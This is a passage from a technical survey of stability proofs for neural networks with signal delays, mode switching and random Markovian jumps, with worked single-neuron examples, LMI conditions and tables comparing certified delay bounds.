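For b = −2 this is π/4, or about 0.79. The formula follows because, at the onset of oscillation, ωτ is greater than π/2 and |b| = √(1 + ω²) is greater than ω. Replacing √(1 + ω²) with ω ignores the leak, so the limit is exact for the neuron without a leak, x′ = −2x(t−τ). With the leak, the limit is about a third lower than the delay the neuron can actually tolerate, but a designer can calculate it by hand. The gap shrinks as the feedback gets stronger and the leak matters less.

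Both limits are delay-dependent conditions, since they involve the length of the delay. Engineers need such conditions for any network whose feedback is too strong for a delay-independent proof.

Delay also weakens Hopfield's guarantee that symmetric networks settle. A network of three neurons that inhibit one another equally, with weights scaled so that their absolute values sum to 1 at each neuron, has stable nonzero states when the gain exceeds 2. Marcus and Westervelt found that at high gain the network also has a stable oscillation if the delay exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69. Its starting history then determines whether it settles into one of the stable states or oscillates. The high-gain analysis covers only oscillations in which the neurons move in step.

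### A functional for a whole network

For n neurons, let x be the state measured from an equilibrium, and let f and f_τ be the corresponding changes in the outputs now and a time τ ago. The network follows

x′ = −Ax + Wf + W₁f_τ,

where W holds the weights of immediate connections and W₁ those of delayed ones. A basic functional is

V = xᵀPx + ∫ f(x(s))ᵀQf(x(s)) ds, with s running from t−τ to t,

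where P and Q are unknown positive definite matrices. Its derivative is

2xᵀP(−Ax + Wf + W₁f_τ) + fᵀQf − f_τᵀQf_τ.

If the activation slopes lie between 0 and 1, the sector bound enters as it did for one neuron, by adding 2fᵀΛ(x − f), where Λ is an unknown diagonal matrix with positive entries. The enlarged total is a quadratic expression in x, f and f_τ, with this matrix of coefficients:

| | x | f | f_τ |
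|---|---|---|---|
| **x** | −PA − AP | PW + Λ | PW₁ |
| **f** | WᵀP + Λ | Q − 2Λ | 0 |
| **f_τ** | W₁ᵀP | 0 | −Q |

If this matrix is negative definite, V falls along every trajectory that is not at rest at the equilibrium. This condition is an LMI in the unknowns P, Q and Λ. The delay does not appear in it, so a solution proves stability for every τ. For the single neuron, the inequality has a solution exactly when |b| < 1. If b is not zero, one solution is P = 1 and Q = Λ = |b|.

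To make use of a known delay, researchers add a term that measures how quickly the state has been changing:

τ ∫∫ x′(θ)ᵀRx′(θ) dθ ds, with θ from t+s to t and s from −τ to 0.

A common design combines these terms with an integral of the activation functions, like the one in the proofs for networks without delay. *Stability Analysis and Data-Driven State Estimation for Generalized Persidskii Systems* (2026) uses the resulting four-term functional for delayed systems whose nonlinear functions act on weighted sums of the states.

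### Tighter bounds on the past

For one neuron with R = 1, the derivative of the double integral is τ²x′(t)² − τ∫x′(s)² ds, where the integral runs from t − τ to t. The second term helps the proof because it is negative, but it depends on every value of x′ over that interval, and an LMI can handle only a finite list of numbers. So the proof replaces the integral with a lower bound computed from such a list. The closer this bound is to the integral, the longer the delay the proof can cover.

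Jensen's inequality uses only the two ends of the interval:

∫ x′(s)² ds ≥ (x − y)²/τ.

It is exact when x changes at a constant rate. On the neuron with b = −2, linearised around zero, the functional

V = (τ² + ½)x² + (4τ² − 1)∫x(s)² ds + τ∫∫x′(θ)² dθ ds

makes every term with a y in it cancel, which leaves dV/dt ≤ −3(1 − τ²)x². This proves stability for delays from 0.5 up to 1, and other weights cover shorter ones. If tanh stays in the equation, the matrix needs an extra term for the sector bound. The same kind of functional then proves global stability for delays up to about 0.95.

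The Wirtinger-based inequality, which *Wirtinger-based Exponential Stability for Time-Delay Systems* (2017) attributes to Seuret and Gouaisbaut, also uses the average m of x over the delay interval:

∫ x′(s)² ds ≥ (x − y)²/τ + 3(x + y − 2m)²/τ.

The extra term is zero when x changes at a constant rate and positive when its path curves in one direction. For example, if x = s² for s from 0 to 1, the true integral is 4/3. Jensen's inequality gives a bound of 1, and the Wirtinger-based inequality gives 4/3.

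At order N, Bessel–Legendre inequalities replace x′ with the polynomial of degree N that fits it best. El Haskouki and Gernandt (2026) point out in *Dissipativity properties of a class of nonlinear time-delay systems via Bessel-Legendre inequalities* that Jensen's inequality is order 0 and the Wirtinger-based one is order 1. Each higher order requires V to include another weighted average of the past.

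Delay partitioning takes another route to the same end by cutting the interval into pieces and applying an inequality to each. With two halves, Jensen's inequality also uses the value of x at time t−τ/2. The gains for the linearised neuron are easy to compute:

| Bound on the integral | What stands in for x′ | Delays proved stable for b = −2 |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen | Its average | Below 1 |
| Jensen on two halves | Its average in each half | Below 1.155 |
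| Wirtinger-based | The best-fitting straight line | Below about 1.201 |
| Exact calculation | No replacement | Below 1.209 |

These gains matter more for large networks, which usually lack the exact answer available for a single neuron. Most papers on the subject evaluate a new refinement by how much it increases the longest delay for which stability is proven in a few standard examples.

El Haskouki and Gernandt show why a bound of low order can fail. They study an equation with a leak rate between 0.60 and 0.65, delayed feedback of strength −1 and a delay of 2.5. They try to prove passivity, which here means that the energy in the output never exceeds the energy supplied plus the energy stored at the start. The proof works at order 2, but no functional of their order-1 form can establish passivity. To prove that order 1 fails, they substitute two sine waves for the present and delayed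 values. The second wave lags the first by 2.77 time units instead of 2.5, so no solution of the equation produces this pair, but the order-1 inequality is too loose to exclude it. This lag equals the delay at which the equation without input becomes unstable.

*On the necessity of sufficient LMI conditions for time-delay systems* (2022) shows that, for linear systems, an LMI with a solution at one order has a solution at every higher order, so raising the order never loses a proof. Bajodek, Gouaisbaut and Seuret (2022), in *Necessary and sufficient stability condition for time-delay systems*, used the same polynomials to construct an exact test. It checks the signs of the eigenvalues of one matrix, and a formula gives the required size of the matrix. For linear systems with a constant delay, enough computation can therefore remove the conservatism. In neural networks, the sector bound is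 a separate source of conservatism that a higher order does not remove.

Varying delays create a further difficulty. If the delay h(t) changes but never exceeds h, the value x(t−h(t)) cuts the interval from t−h to t into two pieces of changing length. Let u and v be the changes in x over the newer and older pieces, and let α = h(t)/h. Jensen's inequality on each piece gives

h∫ x′(s)² ds ≥ u²/α + v²/(1 − α).

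The right-hand side is not linear in α, so a solver would have to check every value of α separately. The reciprocally convex lemma removes α from it. *Exponential stability for time-delay neural networks via new weighted integral inequalities* (Vong, Hoi and Shi, 2020) uses this lemma for delayed networks. In the scalar case, the lemma replaces the right-hand side with u² + v² + 2suv, a valid lower bound for any s between −1 and 1. Dropping the fractions instead would give only u² + v². The solver chooses s, but it must use the same value for all u and v, so some slack remains. The other terms that contain α are linear in it, so the solver needs to check only α = 0 and α = 1.

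All of these refinements enlarge the LMI. In Vong and colleagues' theorem for n neurons, one of the unknowns is an arbitrary 3n × 3n matrix, with 90,000 entries for a hundred neurons. To limit this growth, Vong and colleagues fit the past with a function that jumps at one point, rather than with a higher-degree polynomial. Echakroune, Tissir and Belamfedel Alaoui (2026), in *A Matrix-Separation Approach for Stability of Discrete-Time Systems with Time-Varying Delay*, pursue the same aim for systems that evolve in steps. They report proving stability for longer delays, and with fewer unknowns, than existing methods.

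### Razumikhin's method

In 1956 Razumikhin published a way to keep using an ordinary Lyapunov function for systems with delays. V = x² may rise while large old outputs are still arriving, but this is acceptable as long as V never exceeds its recent maximum. So it is enough to check that V falls whenever it is close to that maximum.

For the neuron, suppose that x(t)² is at least ρ times the largest value of x² in the recent past, with ρ slightly below 1. Then |y| ≤ |x|/√ρ, and

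dV/dt ≤ −2x² + 2|b|x²/√ρ.

If |b| < 1, some ρ below 1 makes the right-hand side negative, so the neuron is stable. The result is the same as Krasovskii's, but this proof does not require a constant delay.

The argument extends to networks and explains why the M-matrix test still works with delays. For neurons with leak rate 1 and no self-connections, passing the test means there are positive numbers dᵢ such that dᵢ > Σⱼ dⱼ|wᵢⱼ|. Whenever some |xᵢ|/dᵢ equals the largest such ratio for any neuron in the recent past, the other neurons' delayed outputs cannot outweigh neuron i's leak, so |xᵢ| must fall. Aktas, Faydasicok and Arik (2023), in *Robust stability of dynamical neural networks with multiple time delays*, review conditions for networks whose weights are known only to lie within intervals, and find that most are M-matrix tests or similar algebraic inequalities.

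The diagonal test no longer guarantees that a network settles when signals are delayed, because it relies on excitation and inhibition offsetting each other at the same moment. Of the earlier two-neuron examples, the pair with weights −0.5 and 1.5 settles at every delay, because it also passes the M-matrix test. The pair with weights −1 and 2 can oscillate if the delay is long enough. If each signal takes a time τ, the exponents λ of small deviations from zero satisfy (λ + 1)² = −2e^(−2λτ). At τ = π/4 this equation has the solution λ = i, and the pair begins to oscillate.

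Razumikhin's method usually gives weaker results than Krasovskii's when stability depends on the length of the delay. For the linearised neuron with b = −2, the equation can be written as x′ = −3x + 2∫x′(s) ds, where the integral covers the last τ units of time. If |x| is at most M over the last 2τ units, then |x′| is at most 3M over the last τ, and the integral term is at most 6τM. The combined leak and feedback term, −3x, outweighs it when 6τ < 3, so the method proves stability for delays below 0.5. Krasovskii's method with Jensen's inequality proved stability for delays up to 1.

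According to *Input-to-state stability of infinite-dimensional systems* (2019), Razumikhin functions are often easier to handle than Krasovskii functionals, but some stable systems have no Razumikhin function, while Krasovskii functionals always exist. Direct comparisons are rare, but Portilla, Alexandrova and colleagues (2021) compared the two methods in *Estimates for solutions of homogeneous time-delay systems*, using equations whose right-hand sides scale like a power of the state greater than 1. They could certify a larger set of starting histories with Krasovskii's method, but got much closer estimates of the size of the response with Razumikhin's. This surprised them because many researchers assume that Razumikhin's method gives only qualitative bounds on convergence.

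### From nearby histories to all of them

The calculation that gave 1.21 uses the linear equation, so it guarantees convergence only from histories near zero. The slope of the activation at zero is not enough to establish convergence from every history. Liz, Tkachenko and Trofimchuk report in *A global stability criterion for scalar functional differential equations* that, for any slope at zero, some smooth, decreasing feedback function makes the leaky neuron oscillate stably. Such a function can be shallow at zero and steep elsewhere. Tanh is steepest at zero, and a stability proof can use this fact through the sector bound. Liz and colleagues conjectured that, for a class of feedback functions that includes −2 tanh(x), local stability at a constant delay implies global stability.

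Even for a single equation without a leak, this kind of claim can be hard to prove. In 1955 Edward Wright studied a population equation equivalent to x′(t) = α(e^(−x(t−1)) − 1). He proved that all solutions converge to zero for α up to 3/2 and conjectured the same for α up to π/2, where local stability ends. The proof of the conjecture came more than 60 years later and relied on rigorous computer calculations, one of which used 78 days of processor time.

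Díaz, Hasík and colleagues (2025), in *Global stability of Wright-type equations with negative Schwarzian*, show that the tanh case is easier. Because tanh is steepest at zero, they can rule out, all the way up to the local limit, the oscillations that would prevent convergence. Marcus and Westervelt's value of π/4 is therefore a global limit for the neuron x′ = −2 tanh(x(t−τ)). For feedback functions that, unlike tanh, are not symmetric about zero, they proved convergence up to 37/24, slightly short of π/2, by evaluating their bounds at 24,336 points with guaranteed error limits.

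### What the proofs assume about the delay

Most theorems for delayed networks assume that the delay has a known upper bound and does not depend on the state. If the delay varies, they also assume a known bound on its rate of change. Vong and colleagues, for example, require the delay h(t) to satisfy 0 ≤ h(t) ≤ h and |h′(t)| ≤ μ. An engineer can measure the longest delay in a wire more easily than in a shared computer network or in a language model's replies.

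When the delay h(t) varies, its rate of change h′ matters because the integral in Krasovskii's functional then has the derivative x² − (1 − h′)y², where y is now x(t − h(t)). If h′ never exceeds some μ < 1, a suitable weight on the integral proves that the neuron is stable for |b| < √(1 − μ). With μ = 0.5, the limit is 0.71. When h′ = 1, the negative term disappears and the neuron keeps receiving the same old value, as happens in any digital controller that holds its last measurement until the next one arrives. Razumikhin's method needs no bound on h′ and proves stability for |b| < 1 in all these cases, so it is less conservative here.

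A delay that varies within a range may be harmful even if every constant delay in that range is harmless. Liz and colleagues report a criterion that guarantees global stability for any delay that varies between 0 and h, however quickly it varies. For b = −2, the criterion requires h below about 1.009, whereas a constant delay is safe for the linearised neuron up to 1.209. The criterion is sharp, because for a larger h, such as 1.1, some periodic pattern of delays between 0 and h destroys the asymptotic stability of the linear equation.

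Two papers from 2025 give delay-independent conditions by other means. *Delay-Independent Stability of Nonlinear Delay Differential Equations via Isospectral Reduction* works with matrices derived from the equation and needs no functional, even for delays that vary. *Delay Independent Safe Control with Neural Networks* treats systems with a neural network in the feedback loop whose states stay non-negative, such as concentrations or queue lengths. Its functional uses a weighted sum of the states instead of a quadratic form, so it needs far fewer unknowns. The guarantee holds only in the region where the network satisfies its sector bound.

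*Refined stability analysis of complex-valued neural networks with time-varying delays* (Thoiyab, Fazly and colleagues, 2026) presents a stability condition for networks whose states are complex numbers. The condition contains no delay value, although the paper assumes that the delay is bounded and that its rate of change is below 1. The proof replaces the varying delay with its constant upper bound in both the equation and the functional, so as printed it covers only constant delays, not the time-varying delays in the title. Anyone who cites a stability theorem in a safety case has to check the proof for such substitutions.

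*Stability Analysis of Pantograph Delay Differential Equations* (2026) does not require an upper bound on the delay. In a pantograph equation the delayed signal is x(qt), with q between 0 and 1, so the delay (1 − q)t grows without bound. The paper integrates x² from qt to t and proves that x′ = −x + bx(qt) is asymptotically stable if b² < q. This condition matches the limit |b| < √(1 − μ), since the delay grows at the rate μ = 1 − q.

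Delays that depend on the state are the hardest to handle, because the length of past history included in the state changes with the state, and two nearby trajectories may receive signals from different times. According to *Well-posedness and asymptotic behavior of difference equations with a time-dependent delay* (2025), even proving that such equations have exactly one solution is difficult, and much work on their stability remains.

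Recent results cover special cases. *Discrete Lyapunov functional for cyclic systems of differential equations* (2025) considers rings of units in which each responds to the next and only one connection has a delay. In one example, a signal arrives once an accumulated quantity reaches a threshold. If that quantity builds up at a rate of at least a, the delay is at most the threshold divided by a. The functional counts sign changes in the recent past, so its values are whole numbers. It limits how the ring can oscillate, but does not by itself prove that the ring settles.

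*Adaptive Control and Mittag-Leffler Stability of Caputo Fractional Systems with State-Dependent Delays* (2026) comes closer to Hopfield's equation. Its test case is a network of three tanh neurons whose delay varies between 0.35 and 0.65 seconds, depending on their activity. But the network also has an adaptive controller and follows a fractional-order equation, in which the rate of change depends on the network's entire past.

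## Proofs for networks that switch or jump between modes

So far, the weights and leak rates have stayed fixed while the network runs. In practice they can change abruptly, such as when a connection fails or a controller replaces one set of gains with another. Each setting is a mode with its own equation, and a switching signal specifies which mode is active at each moment. *Stability Criteria for Switched and Hybrid Systems* (Shorten, Wirth and colleagues) gives the example of a car with a manual gearbox, whose response to the throttle depends on the gear.

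### Stable modes, unstable whole

A system that switches between modes can diverge even if each mode is stable. *Intrinsic Stability* (Reber and Webb, 2019) shows this with two discrete-time modes. Mode P takes the state (x₁, x₂) to (εx₁ + x₂, εx₂), and mode Q takes it to (εx₁, x₁ + εx₂).

Let ε = 0.1. Both modes have 0.1 as their only eigenvalue, so each one, repeated on its own, drives every state to zero. For example, three steps of P take (0, 1) to (1, 0.1), then (0.2, 0.01), then (0.03, 0.001). But if the modes alternate, P adds the full value of x₂ to the first position, and Q adds the full value of x₁ to the second. A step of P followed by a step of Q multiplies the state by the matrix with rows (0.01, 0.1) and (0.1, 1.01), whose larger eigenvalue is about 1.02. In the worst direction, the state grows by about 2% with each pair of steps and doubles after about 35 pairs. The other eigenvalue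 is about 0.0001, so states that start exactly along its direction shrink to zero, although any small disturbance off that direction makes the state grow eventually. Reber and Webb's statement that every nonzero start diverges is therefore slightly too strong.

Two-neuron networks can fail in the same way. Let w₁₂ and w₂₁ be −1 and 4 in one mode and 4 and −1 in the other. Both modes pass the diagonal test, so each settles at zero on its own. If the network alternates very quickly and spends half its time in each mode, it behaves like a network with the average weights, 1.5 and 1.5. Averaging removes the inhibition that kept each mode stable, so the neurons excite each other, zero is unstable, and from almost every start the state ends up near (1.29, 1.29) or (−1.29, −1.29).

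### The joint spectral radius

For linear modes A₁, …, A_M that evolve in steps, the joint spectral radius measures the fastest growth that any switching signal can produce:

ρ = lim max ‖A_σ(k) ⋯ A_σ(2) A_σ(1)‖^(1/k) as k → ∞.

The maximum runs over all sequences of k modes, and ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which A can lengthen a vector. The system is stable under arbitrary switching if and only if ρ < 1, as recalled in *Iterative graph lifting for automatic design of path-complete stability certificates* (2026). Neither P nor Q can lengthen a vector by more than a factor of 1.01 in one step, and alternating them achieves that rate in the long run, so ρ is about 1.01.

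Most sets of matrices have no such shortcut. The eigenvalues of any product of k modes give a lower bound on ρ, and the norms of all products of length k give an upper bound. The best lower and upper bounds approach each other as k grows, a result that Shorten and colleagues credit to Berger and Wang. If ρ differs from 1, a long enough calculation will therefore show whether it is above or below 1, but two modes have over a billion products of length 30. No algorithm can decide in every case whether ρ ≤ 1. According to *A note on the Joint Spectral Radius* (2015), this holds even for matrices of rational numbers, and in 2015 nobody knew whether an algorithm could decide if ρ < 1.

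### One Lyapunov function for every mode

If a single function V falls in every mode, it keeps falling however the modes alternate. Shorten and colleagues report that, conversely, if a finite set of linear modes is exponentially stable under arbitrary switching, the modes share a Lyapunov function.

To look for a common quadratic Lyapunov function, V = xᵀPx, a solver searches for a single matrix P that makes AᵢᵀP + PAᵢ negative definite for every mode i. These conditions form a linear matrix inequality (LMI). But a stable switched system may have no common quadratic Lyapunov function, and the level curves of the common Lyapunov functions it does have can be arbitrarily complicated. Solvers also become ineffective when the number of modes is very large.

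Checking whether two stable modes with two state variables share a quadratic Lyapunov function doesn't require a solver. Shorten and colleagues report that such a function exists if and only if neither A₁A₂ nor A₁A₂⁻¹ has a negative real eigenvalue. When the two-neuron modes above are linearised around zero, A₁A₂⁻¹ has eigenvalues −0.38 and −2.62, so the linearised modes have no common quadratic Lyapunov function.

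The modes of a nonlinear network can share the function behind the diagonal test, because V = 2 Σᵢ pᵢ∫fᵢ does not contain the weights. If the modes differ only in their weights, the network is stable under any switching when one choice of the pᵢ passes the test in every mode. The milder modes, for example, have weights −1 and 2 in one and 2 and −1 in the other. With p₁ = p₂ = 1, the test matrix in both modes has −2 on its diagonal and 1 elsewhere. This matrix is negative definite, so the network settles at zero under any switching.

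These proofs also need an equilibrium that all modes share. Reber and Webb give an example of two discrete-time Cohen–Grossberg networks with different constant inputs. In each network, the influences on any one neuron add up to at most 0.95, so the largest difference between two trajectories shrinks by at least 5% per step, whichever network is active. The trajectories therefore converge to each other, but they never settle if the switching continues, because the two networks have different equilibria. With all inputs set to zero, both networks have their equilibrium at zero, and every trajectory converges to it.

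Signal delay makes a common function harder to find. Aleksandrov and Mason (2019), in *On Lyapunov-Krasovskii Functionals for Switched Nonlinear Systems with Delay*, consider the modes

x′ = −0.2x + 0.1x(t−τ) and x′ = −0.9x + 0.8x(t−τ).

With τ = 0, both modes reduce to x′ = −0.1x. With a delay, a candidate functional is V = |x| + m∫|x(s)| ds, where the integral covers the last τ units of time. The first mode needs m between 0.1 and 0.2 and the second needs m between 0.8 and 0.9, so no functional of this form works for both. Razumikhin's method still proves the switched system stable. When |x| is at its recent maximum, the delayed term is at most 0.1|x| in the first mode and 0.8|x| in the second, so |x| falls at a rate of at least 0.1|x| in both.

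Reber and Webb also cover switching and delay together. For each mode, they form a matrix of upper bounds on how strongly each neuron responds to each of the others. They then build every possible matrix by choosing each row from the corresponding rows of the modes' matrices. If all the eigenvalues of these matrices have magnitude below 1 and the modes share an equilibrium, the network converges to that equilibrium however it switches between modes. The delays may vary in any way up to a fixed maximum of any size.

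### One Lyapunov function per mode

If stable modes have no common function, slow switching can still be safe. Give each mode p its own Lyapunov function Vₚ and suppose that two numbers λ > 0 and μ ≥ 1 satisfy

dVₚ/dt ≤ −λVₚ while mode p is active, and Vₚ(x) ≤ μV_q(x) for all modes p, q and all states x.

Here λ is the guaranteed rate of decay within a mode, and μ is the largest factor by which the measured value can jump when the system switches and another function takes over. (This μ is a plain number, not the matrix measure.) After N switches in a time t, the active function is at most μ^N e^(−λt) times its starting value. If each stay lasts at least τ, N grows no faster than t/τ, and the decay outweighs the jumps when

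τ > ln μ/λ.

For μ = 4 and λ = 0.5, the threshold is 1.386/0.5, or about 2.8 time units. When μ = 1, all the functions coincide and the modes can switch at any speed.

*Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time* (Hespanha and Morse, 1999) relaxed the requirement that every stay in a mode last at least a dwell time τ. It allows up to N₀ + t/τ switches in any interval of length t, where τ is now the average dwell time and N₀ is the chatter bound, so a few stays may be short if the average is long enough. The average dwell time needed for stability does not depend on N₀, but the size of the response does. With μ = 4 and N₀ = 5, the bound on V begins at 4⁵ = 1,024 times V's starting value, which allows the state to reach about 32 times its starting size. A circuit can burn out at that size before the state decays.

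For linear modes and quadratic functions, the conditions are matrix inequalities in the matrices Pₚ. But finding the best threshold is not an LMI problem, because λ and μ are also unknown and multiply the matrices. *Linear Programming based Lower Bounds on Average Dwell-Time via Multiple Lyapunov Functions* (Hafstein and Tanwani, 2023) fixes μ, uses piecewise linear functions instead of quadratic ones and solves a linear program, then repeats the calculation for other values of μ.

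Requiring a minimum average dwell time guarantees less than requiring every stay in a mode to last that long. In *Converse Lyapunov Results for Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time*, Della Rossa and Tanwani (2024) prove that a system with two modes is stable if every stay lasts at least 2.1 time units. They then alternate stays of 1.11 in the first mode and 4.71 in the second. The average stay is 2.91, but the state, starting from (1, 0), grows by about 10% per cycle. The short stay, which a fixed dwell time of 2.1 would rule out, ends just when the first mode has stretched the state the most. Using Hafstein and Tanwani's method, they could prove stability only for average dwell times above 5.47, so the threshold lies between 2.91 and 5.47.

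A controller may also detect a switch late and briefly apply the gains for the wrong mode. Vu and Morgansen's *Stability of Feedback Switched Systems with State and Switching Delays* gives a condition for this case that combines upper limits on both delays with a lower limit on the average dwell time.

### Random jumps

The proofs so far cover the worst switching signal in some class, but random switching can be much less destabilizing. If a fair coin toss selects P or Q at each step, the average squared length of the state eventually falls by almost half per step, because long runs of alternation are rare. *Probabilistic Analysis of the Random Spectral Radius for a Matrix Family* (2025) defines a growth rate for such randomly sampled products, as a counterpart to the joint spectral radius.

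Most work on neural networks that jump between modes assumes Markovian jumps, where the probability of the next mode can depend on the current one. In continuous time, a system in mode i jumps to mode j within a short time h with probability about γᵢⱼh, where the rate γᵢⱼ does not depend on how long the system has been in mode i. The time spent in mode i then follows an exponential distribution, with a mean of one divided by the total rate of leaving that mode.

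To prove stability, use V = xᵀPᵢx in mode i. V changes as the state moves and also whenever a jump replaces Pᵢ with Pⱼ. Its expected rate of change is

xᵀ[AᵢᵀPᵢ + PᵢAᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ γᵢⱼ(Pⱼ − Pᵢ)]x.

If positive definite matrices P₁, …, P_M make the bracket negative definite for every i, the system is mean-square stable, meaning that the expected value of |x|² converges to zero from every initial state. The inequalities are coupled because each contains the matrices of other modes, but they are linear in all the matrices and form an LMI. For linear modes, the condition is also necessary. *Infinite-horizon Linear Optimal Control of Markov Jump Systems without Mode Observation* (2015) gives the corresponding necessary and sufficient equations for discrete-time systems. For neural networks, each mode also needs a sector-bound term, and the condition is only sufficient.

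*Stability Checking of Markov Jump Linear Systems via Probabilistic Temporal Logic* (Becker and Hermanns, 2026) describes an equivalent test for discrete-time linear systems, which checks whether the eigenvalues of a single matrix all have magnitude below 1. The matrix has one row for each combination of a mode and an ordered pair of state variables, so three modes and a hundred variables give 30,000 rows. The paper also notes that requiring stability from every starting state can be too strict when the unstable ones are physically impossible, and proposes a way to restrict the check to a chosen set of starting states.

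### A neuron with a recurring fault

Suppose that a neuron with leak rate 1 normally has a self-weight of −1, and that a recurring fault changes it to 1.5. Near zero, the equation is x′ = −2x in the normal mode and x′ = 0.5x in the faulty mode. Faults arrive at rate 1 and end at rate q. With V = p₁x² in the faulty mode and V = p₂x² in the normal mode, the inequalities are

p₁ + q(p₂ − p₁) < 0 and −4p₂ + (p₁ − p₂) < 0.

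The second condition requires p₁ < 5p₂. The two conditions have a common solution exactly when q > 1.25. For q = 1.5, one solution is p₁ = 4 and p₂ = 1, so the neuron is mean-square stable even though one of its modes is unstable.

For q = 1.2, there is no solution and the mean square grows, but the state still converges to zero with probability 1, a property called almost-sure stability. In the long run, the neuron spends 1/(1 + q), or about 45%, of its time in the faulty mode, so the logarithm of |x| changes at an average rate of 0.45 × 0.5 − 0.55 × 2, or about −0.86.

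| Rate at which faults end | Share of time in faulty mode | Growth rate of \|x\| on almost every path | Growth rate of the mean of x² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 83% | 0.08 | 0.83 |
| 1.2 | 45% | −0.86 | 0.04 |
| 1.5 | 40% | −1.00 | −0.19 |

The two notions give different results at q = 1.2 because a few very long faults dominate the mean. During a fault of length t, x² grows by a factor of e^t. The average of this factor over all fault lengths is q/(q − 1), which is 6 for q = 1.2 and 3 for q = 1.5. A period in the normal mode multiplies x² by 1/5 on average, so one fault followed by one normal period multiplies the mean of x² by 1.2 when q = 1.2 and by 0.6 when q = 1.5. When q = 1.2, only about six faults in a million last longer than 10 time units, but each of those multiplies x² by more than 22,000.

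Mean-square stability is a stronger property than almost-sure stability. *Almost Sure and Moment Exponential Stability of Regime-Switching Jump Diffusions* (2017) proves, for a broad class of systems with random modes and noise, that exponential decay of a moment such as the mean square implies almost-sure exponential stability. *Disease spread over randomly switched large-scale networks* (2015) restates a simple sufficient test for linear systems with several variables. Such a system is almost surely stable if the average of its modes' matrix measures, weighted by the share of time spent in each mode, is negative.

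Mean-square stability is the better requirement when an engineer needs to limit how often the state exceeds a danger level, because the probability that |x| exceeds c at a given time is at most the mean of x² divided by c². Almost-sure stability does not limit how high the state peaks before it decays.

The mean-square result also depends heavily on the estimated rates. An engineer who estimates q = 1.5 when the true value is 1.2 will certify a neuron whose mean square grows. The standard error of an estimate from n observed faults is about q/√n, so an estimate of 1.5 needs about 144 faults to be two standard errors above the threshold of 1.25. A reliable machine may not have that many faults in its lifetime.

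### Uncertain rates and changing delays

A proof can allow for some of this uncertainty. With p₁ = 4 and p₂ = 1, the first inequality for the neuron becomes 4 − 3q < 0, which holds for every q above 4/3. The engineer then needs only a reliable lower limit on q.

With more modes, an engineer may know how often the system leaves a mode but not where it goes. The engineer can then check the inequality once for each possible destination, as if every exit led there. These checks suffice because the rates enter the inequality linearly, so any actual division among the destinations is a weighted average of these cases. *Weight Try-Once-Discard Protocol-Based L_2 L_infinity State Estimation for Markovian Jumping Neural Networks* (2023) allows unknown entries in the table of transition probabilities for neural networks that evolve in steps. *Reachable set estimation for discrete-time Markovian jump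 neural networks* (Tian, Ao and Shi, 2023) allows uncertain probabilities in bounding the states that a delayed network can reach.

The exponential distribution of the time spent in each mode is a separate assumption, and often a poor one. It implies that a repair that has lasted an hour is no more likely to finish in the next minute than one that has just begun. Semi-Markov models allow other distributions but keep the random order of modes, which *Stabilization of continuous-time Markov/semi-Markov jump linear systems via finite data-rate feedback* (2021) describes with a chain that records only the jumps.

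The distribution of fault lengths can change whether the neuron is mean-square stable. For q = 1.2, the average fault lasts 0.83 time units. If every fault lasted exactly that long, it would multiply x² by e^0.83 = 2.3 instead of 6 on average, and the neuron would be mean-square stable. If the probability of a fault longer than t falls more slowly than e^(−t), the mean of x² after a fault is infinite, however short the average fault. Almost-sure stability of this neuron depends only on the average lengths.

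Delays can also change with the mode, for example when a communication line becomes congested. In mode i, the integral in the Lyapunov–Krasovskii functional V covers the last τᵢ units of time, so a jump to a mode with a longer delay lengthens the integral and raises V. A common remedy is to add a double integral over the range between the shortest and longest delays. Its derivative contains a negative term that cancels the expected increase from jumps, but also a positive term proportional to the jump rate and the width of the range. *Robust Adaptive Sliding Mode Control of Markovian Jump Systems* (2017) derives LMI conditions for systems with mode-dependent, time-varying delays and partly unknown rates. *Mixed H₂/H∞ Control of Delayed Markov Jump Linear Systems* (Mei, 2019) lists Hopfield networks among the applications of delayed jump systems and treats controllers that observe the current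 mode late.

### What determines the mode

All the Markovian results above assume a finite list of modes. If a component fails in a way not on the list, the proof does not cover the resulting behaviour.

The standard theory also assumes fixed jump rates, but these rates can change as components age or people change operating procedures. When a decision policy affects the jumps, as in *Switched Linear Systems Meet Markov Decision Processes* (2019), each fixed policy produces its own Markov chain, so an operator who changes the policy must check stability again.

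Finally, the proof assumes that the jump rates do not depend on the state. A fault may last longer when the neuron's activity is high because the component overheats, and a software tool modelled as a jumping component may fail more often under heavy load. The proof sometimes still works in such cases. The inequalities with p₁ = 4 and p₂ = 1 hold whenever faults end at a rate above 4/3 and arrive at a rate below 4/3. If both rates stay at least a fixed distance from 4/3, they can vary with time or with the state and the neuron is still mean-square stable.

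An adversary who controls the mode can break any such limits by keeping the neuron in its faulty mode, where the state grows. To protect against an adversary, a proof must hold for arbitrary switching, which is impossible here because the faulty mode is unstable on its own.

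## Numerical examples in the stability literature

Most papers on delayed networks end with a table of the longest delay for which each of several criteria can prove a small network stable. The newest criterion usually allows the longest delay. A plot of one simulated trajectory often follows. *Multiple integral inequalities and stability analysis of time delay systems* (Gyurkovics and Takács, 2016) notes that researchers compare methods mainly on such numerical examples.

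### A four-neuron network

Vong and colleagues give a typical case. Their second example has four neurons with 16 immediate and 16 delayed connections, leak rates between 0.45 and 1.28, and maximum activation slopes between 0.11 and 0.80. They took the weights from earlier papers and did not link them to any device or task.

To fill in one entry of the table, a researcher fixes μ, the limit on how fast the delay may change, and picks a trial delay h. A solver then searches for matrices that satisfy the linear matrix inequality (LMI). If it finds them, the network is stable for all delays up to h that respect the limit μ, and the researcher tries a larger h. The largest value that succeeds goes into the table. For μ = 0.5, Vong and colleagues report these values:

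| Year of criterion | Longest certified delay | Unknowns for n neurons | Unknowns for 4 neurons | Unknowns for 1,000 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 2.5379 | 3n² + 12n | 96 | 3.0 million |
| 2009 | 2.6711 | 4.5n² + 17.5n | 142 | 4.5 million |
| 2014 | 3.4311 | 13n² + 6n | 232 | 13.0 million |
| 2015 | 3.6954 | 7n² + 8n | 144 | 7.0 million |
| 2017 | 3.8709 | 20.5n² + 12.5n | 378 | 20.5 million |
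| 2020 | 4.2050 | 20.5n² + 11.5n | 374 | 20.5 million |

Over twelve years, the certified delay rose by 66%, while the number of unknowns almost quadrupled. However, the 2015 criterion certified a longer delay than the 2014 one with far fewer unknowns, and Vong and colleagues eliminated four unknowns by dropping a term that did not affect the result.

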